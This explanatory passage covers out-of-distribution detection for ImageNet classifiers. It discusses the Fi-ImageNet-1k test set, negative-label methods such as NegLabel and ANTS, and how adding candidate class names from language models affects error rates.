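They found a known class in 962 of the images and couldn't tell whether another 980 showed one. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet class, but 197 of those did show one. Even careful relabelling therefore needs a further check to produce a clean OOD set.

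The 655 images cover 522 classes. Slightly more than half show a close relative of the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Others show something more loosely related to the label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

On Fi-ImageNet-1k, EVA02-L's best FPR@95 is 65.0%, with an AUROC of 84.2%. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 30 classifiers, and the best, DINOv3-7B, had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. Switching from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L lowers FPR@95 from 59.4% to 16.9% on NINCO, but only from 80.2% to 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

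The small number of images makes these figures less precise but doesn't make them higher. The standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 655) = 1.9 percentage points,

so EVA02-L's true rate on images of this kind probably lies between 61% and 69%. The lead of DINOv3-7B over EVA02-L is much too small to mean anything. Rozumnyi and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of 14 older sets or collections. The average over the samples never differed from the full result by more than 0.13 points.

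The selection method matters more, because the set contains only images that the people who built ImageNet mistakenly accepted as a known class. A random photograph of a Denison barb would probably be easier to detect as OOD. However, selecting images based on human error avoids ImageNet-O's bias against one particular network.

It may introduce a bias against all networks, though, because they were trained on labels with the same kind of mistakes. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set. If the 1.2 million training images contain such errors at the same rate, about 16,000 of them show an unknown class under a known label. A network trained on tayras labelled "weasel" can be expected to accept another tayra. It is not known how much of the 65% this explains.

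A detector also can't identify these images by their source, because they come from the same collection as the known ones. They are OOD only because none of the 1,000 class names fits them, so a detector that perfectly recognized what ImageNet photographs look like should accept all 655.

### Adding names of unknown classes

Image-text models such as CLIP let an operator add class names to the list of possible answers. Fort and colleagues tried this in 2021 using CLIP without further training. AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 69.5% when the list contained only the CIFAR-100 class names, and 94.7% when it also included the ten CIFAR-10 names.

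An operator usually doesn't know which names to add. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, therefore use thousands of WordNet words in NegLabel, which scores an image by

S(x) = Σ exp(s_k / τ) / [Σ exp(s_k / τ) + Σ exp(n_j / τ)],

where s_k is the image's similarity to the k-th known class name, n_j is its similarity to the j-th extra name, and τ is 0.01. The score is the share of the total match that goes to the known names, so a low value marks the image as unusual.

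Suppose a photograph of a fur seal has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea lion" and 0.32 to "fur seal", and the other names hardly matter. If "fur seal" is among the extra names, the score is

e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e³²) = 12%,

and the detector can reject the image. If the extra names are all things like "teapot", with similarities around 0.10, the score is almost exactly 100%, even with 10,000 of them.

NegLabel's selection rule tends to leave out the names that near-OOD detection needs. It keeps the 10,000 candidate words farthest from all the known class names, which is meant to stop images of known classes from matching an extra name by accident. This works on far-OOD images. On the older four-source suite, Jiang and colleagues measured an FPR@95 of 25.4% with the distant words and 34.7% with randomly chosen ones.

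Rozumnyi and colleagues used the same formula with different names. For each known class, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that are easy to confuse with it in a photograph but aren't on the ImageNet-1K list. This gave about 19,600 "sibling" names. They also tried the true names of the 522 classes in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The first results column gives FPR@95 for SigLIP2-g, a large image-text model, and the others give the average over eight such models.

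| Extra names | Fi-ImageNet-1k, SigLIP2-g | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | SSB-hard | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant WordNet words | 68.9% | 74.6% | 44.9% | 62.3% | 1.2% |
| Sibling names | 51.3% | 58.6% | 50.4% | 61.8% | 40.4% |
| Both | 51.2% | 58.8% | 40.7% | 57.6% | 5.2% |
| True names | 6.0% | 13.8% | 5.3% | 22.9% | – |

Without any extra names, SigLIP2-g's best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 71.8%. Adding the WordNet words raised this by only three points, while adding the sibling names raised it by 20. On the plants, the WordNet words did better than the sibling names. The combined list does best on NINCO, possibly because NINCO mixes close relatives with unrelated things.

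An earlier method, EOE, also gets names from a language model, but generates a single list for all the known classes together. With 500 names, it reached 64.6% on Fi-ImageNet-1k with SigLIP2-g. Its average over the eight models had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across generated lists, compared with at most 1.5 for the sibling names.

SigLIP2-g's 6.0% with true names shows that its features contain most of the information needed to separate these images from the known ones, so missing features can't be the main reason for its 71.8% without extra names. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is finding the right names.

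That probably explains most of the gap, but the lists also differ in length. There are 522 true names and about 19,600 sibling names, and each wrong name is another chance for a known image to match by accident. When Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled ten generated lists, which must have covered more of the unknown classes, the average error on Fi-ImageNet-1k rose slightly, from about 59% to 60.9%. Adding the true names to the full sibling list would show how much of the remaining gap comes from missing names and how much from extra ones.

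### Names written while the detector runs

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ANTS*, choose the names by looking at the images that arrive during use. ANTS, which they revised in 2026, has four steps:

1. It scores incoming images with NegLabel and stores the ones that look most unusual.
2. A multimodal language model describes each stored image in fewer than eight words, without using the name of the predicted class. One description is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky." These sentences serve as extra names for far-OOD detection.
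3. ANTS counts which known classes CLIP predicts most often for recent images. For those classes, the language model suggests names that resemble both the class and the image. For one picture it suggested "donut", "muffin" and "croissant", among others.
4. ANTS computes a NegLabel score with each of the two lists and takes a weighted average.

If the stored images have an average score of a with the sentences and b with the similar names, the weight on the sentences is

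λ = (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)].

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the sentences get a weight of 0.67. The list that better matches the stored images gets more weight, so the operator doesn't have to decide in advance whether to expect near-OOD or far-OOD images.

Restricting the similar names to a few known classes also keeps the list short, which should reduce accidental matches. Zhu and colleagues report that ANTS lowers FPR@95 on ImageNet by 3.25 points on near-OOD and 3.1 points on far-OOD, compared with the previous best methods.

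These gains may not carry over to ordinary use. Benchmarks normally mix the known images with one OOD set at a time, so the stored images share a theme and the language model can write names that fit that theme. If only one image in a thousand were unknown, and each unknown image were of a different kind, most of the stored images would be odd-looking photographs of known classes. The language model would then write names for those photographs, which could lead the detector to reject more known images.

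The approach has also spread to object detection, where a model has to find and label each object in a picture. *NegAS* (2026) prompts a language model for candidate names, scores each name by its similarity to the known class it least resembles, and keeps the names with the lowest scores. A close sibling of one known class can still be kept if it is very different from another, but the rule does not favour siblings.

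### Whether a named class is still unknown

When the list includes the true names of the out-of-distribution classes, such as "fur seal", rejecting a fur seal is ordinary recognition. The model matches each image to one of the 1,000 known classes or 522 others, and the detector only checks which group the match falls in. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore treat the 6.0% as a bound on what better names could achieve, not as the result of a usable detector.

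Giving a detector example outliers has the same effect as giving it their names. When Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on the features of their best ViT, using one labelled image from each CIFAR-10 outlier class, AUROC rose to 98.7%. This is useful to an operator who knows which outliers to expect, but the score no longer measures how the detector responds to unexpected inputs.

The sibling names are a fairer case, because GPT-5.4 wrote them from the list of known classes without seeing the test images. They test whether a language model can anticipate what might appear. A wildlife survey can reasonably rely on this, since most animals that pass a camera already have names and the likely confusions are well documented.

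It is less helpful for a species that nobody has described or a product that doesn't exist yet. None of the names is then correct, so the detector can succeed only if the image happens to match an extra name better than a known one. For example, a newly discovered seal might or might not match the extra name "fur seal" better than the known name "sea lion". The ImageNet test sets can't be used to measure how often this works, because all their classes already have names.

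The genomics test, which Ren and colleagues also used, comes closer to real novelty because its known classes are bacteria discovered before 2011 and its OOD classes are bacteria discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on unlabelled DNA sequences, which included classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 but none of the OOD classes. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 77.5%, up from 64.8% for an earlier network without pretraining. Pretraining can therefore help with classes that are absent from all the training data, although the change of architecture may account for part of the gain.
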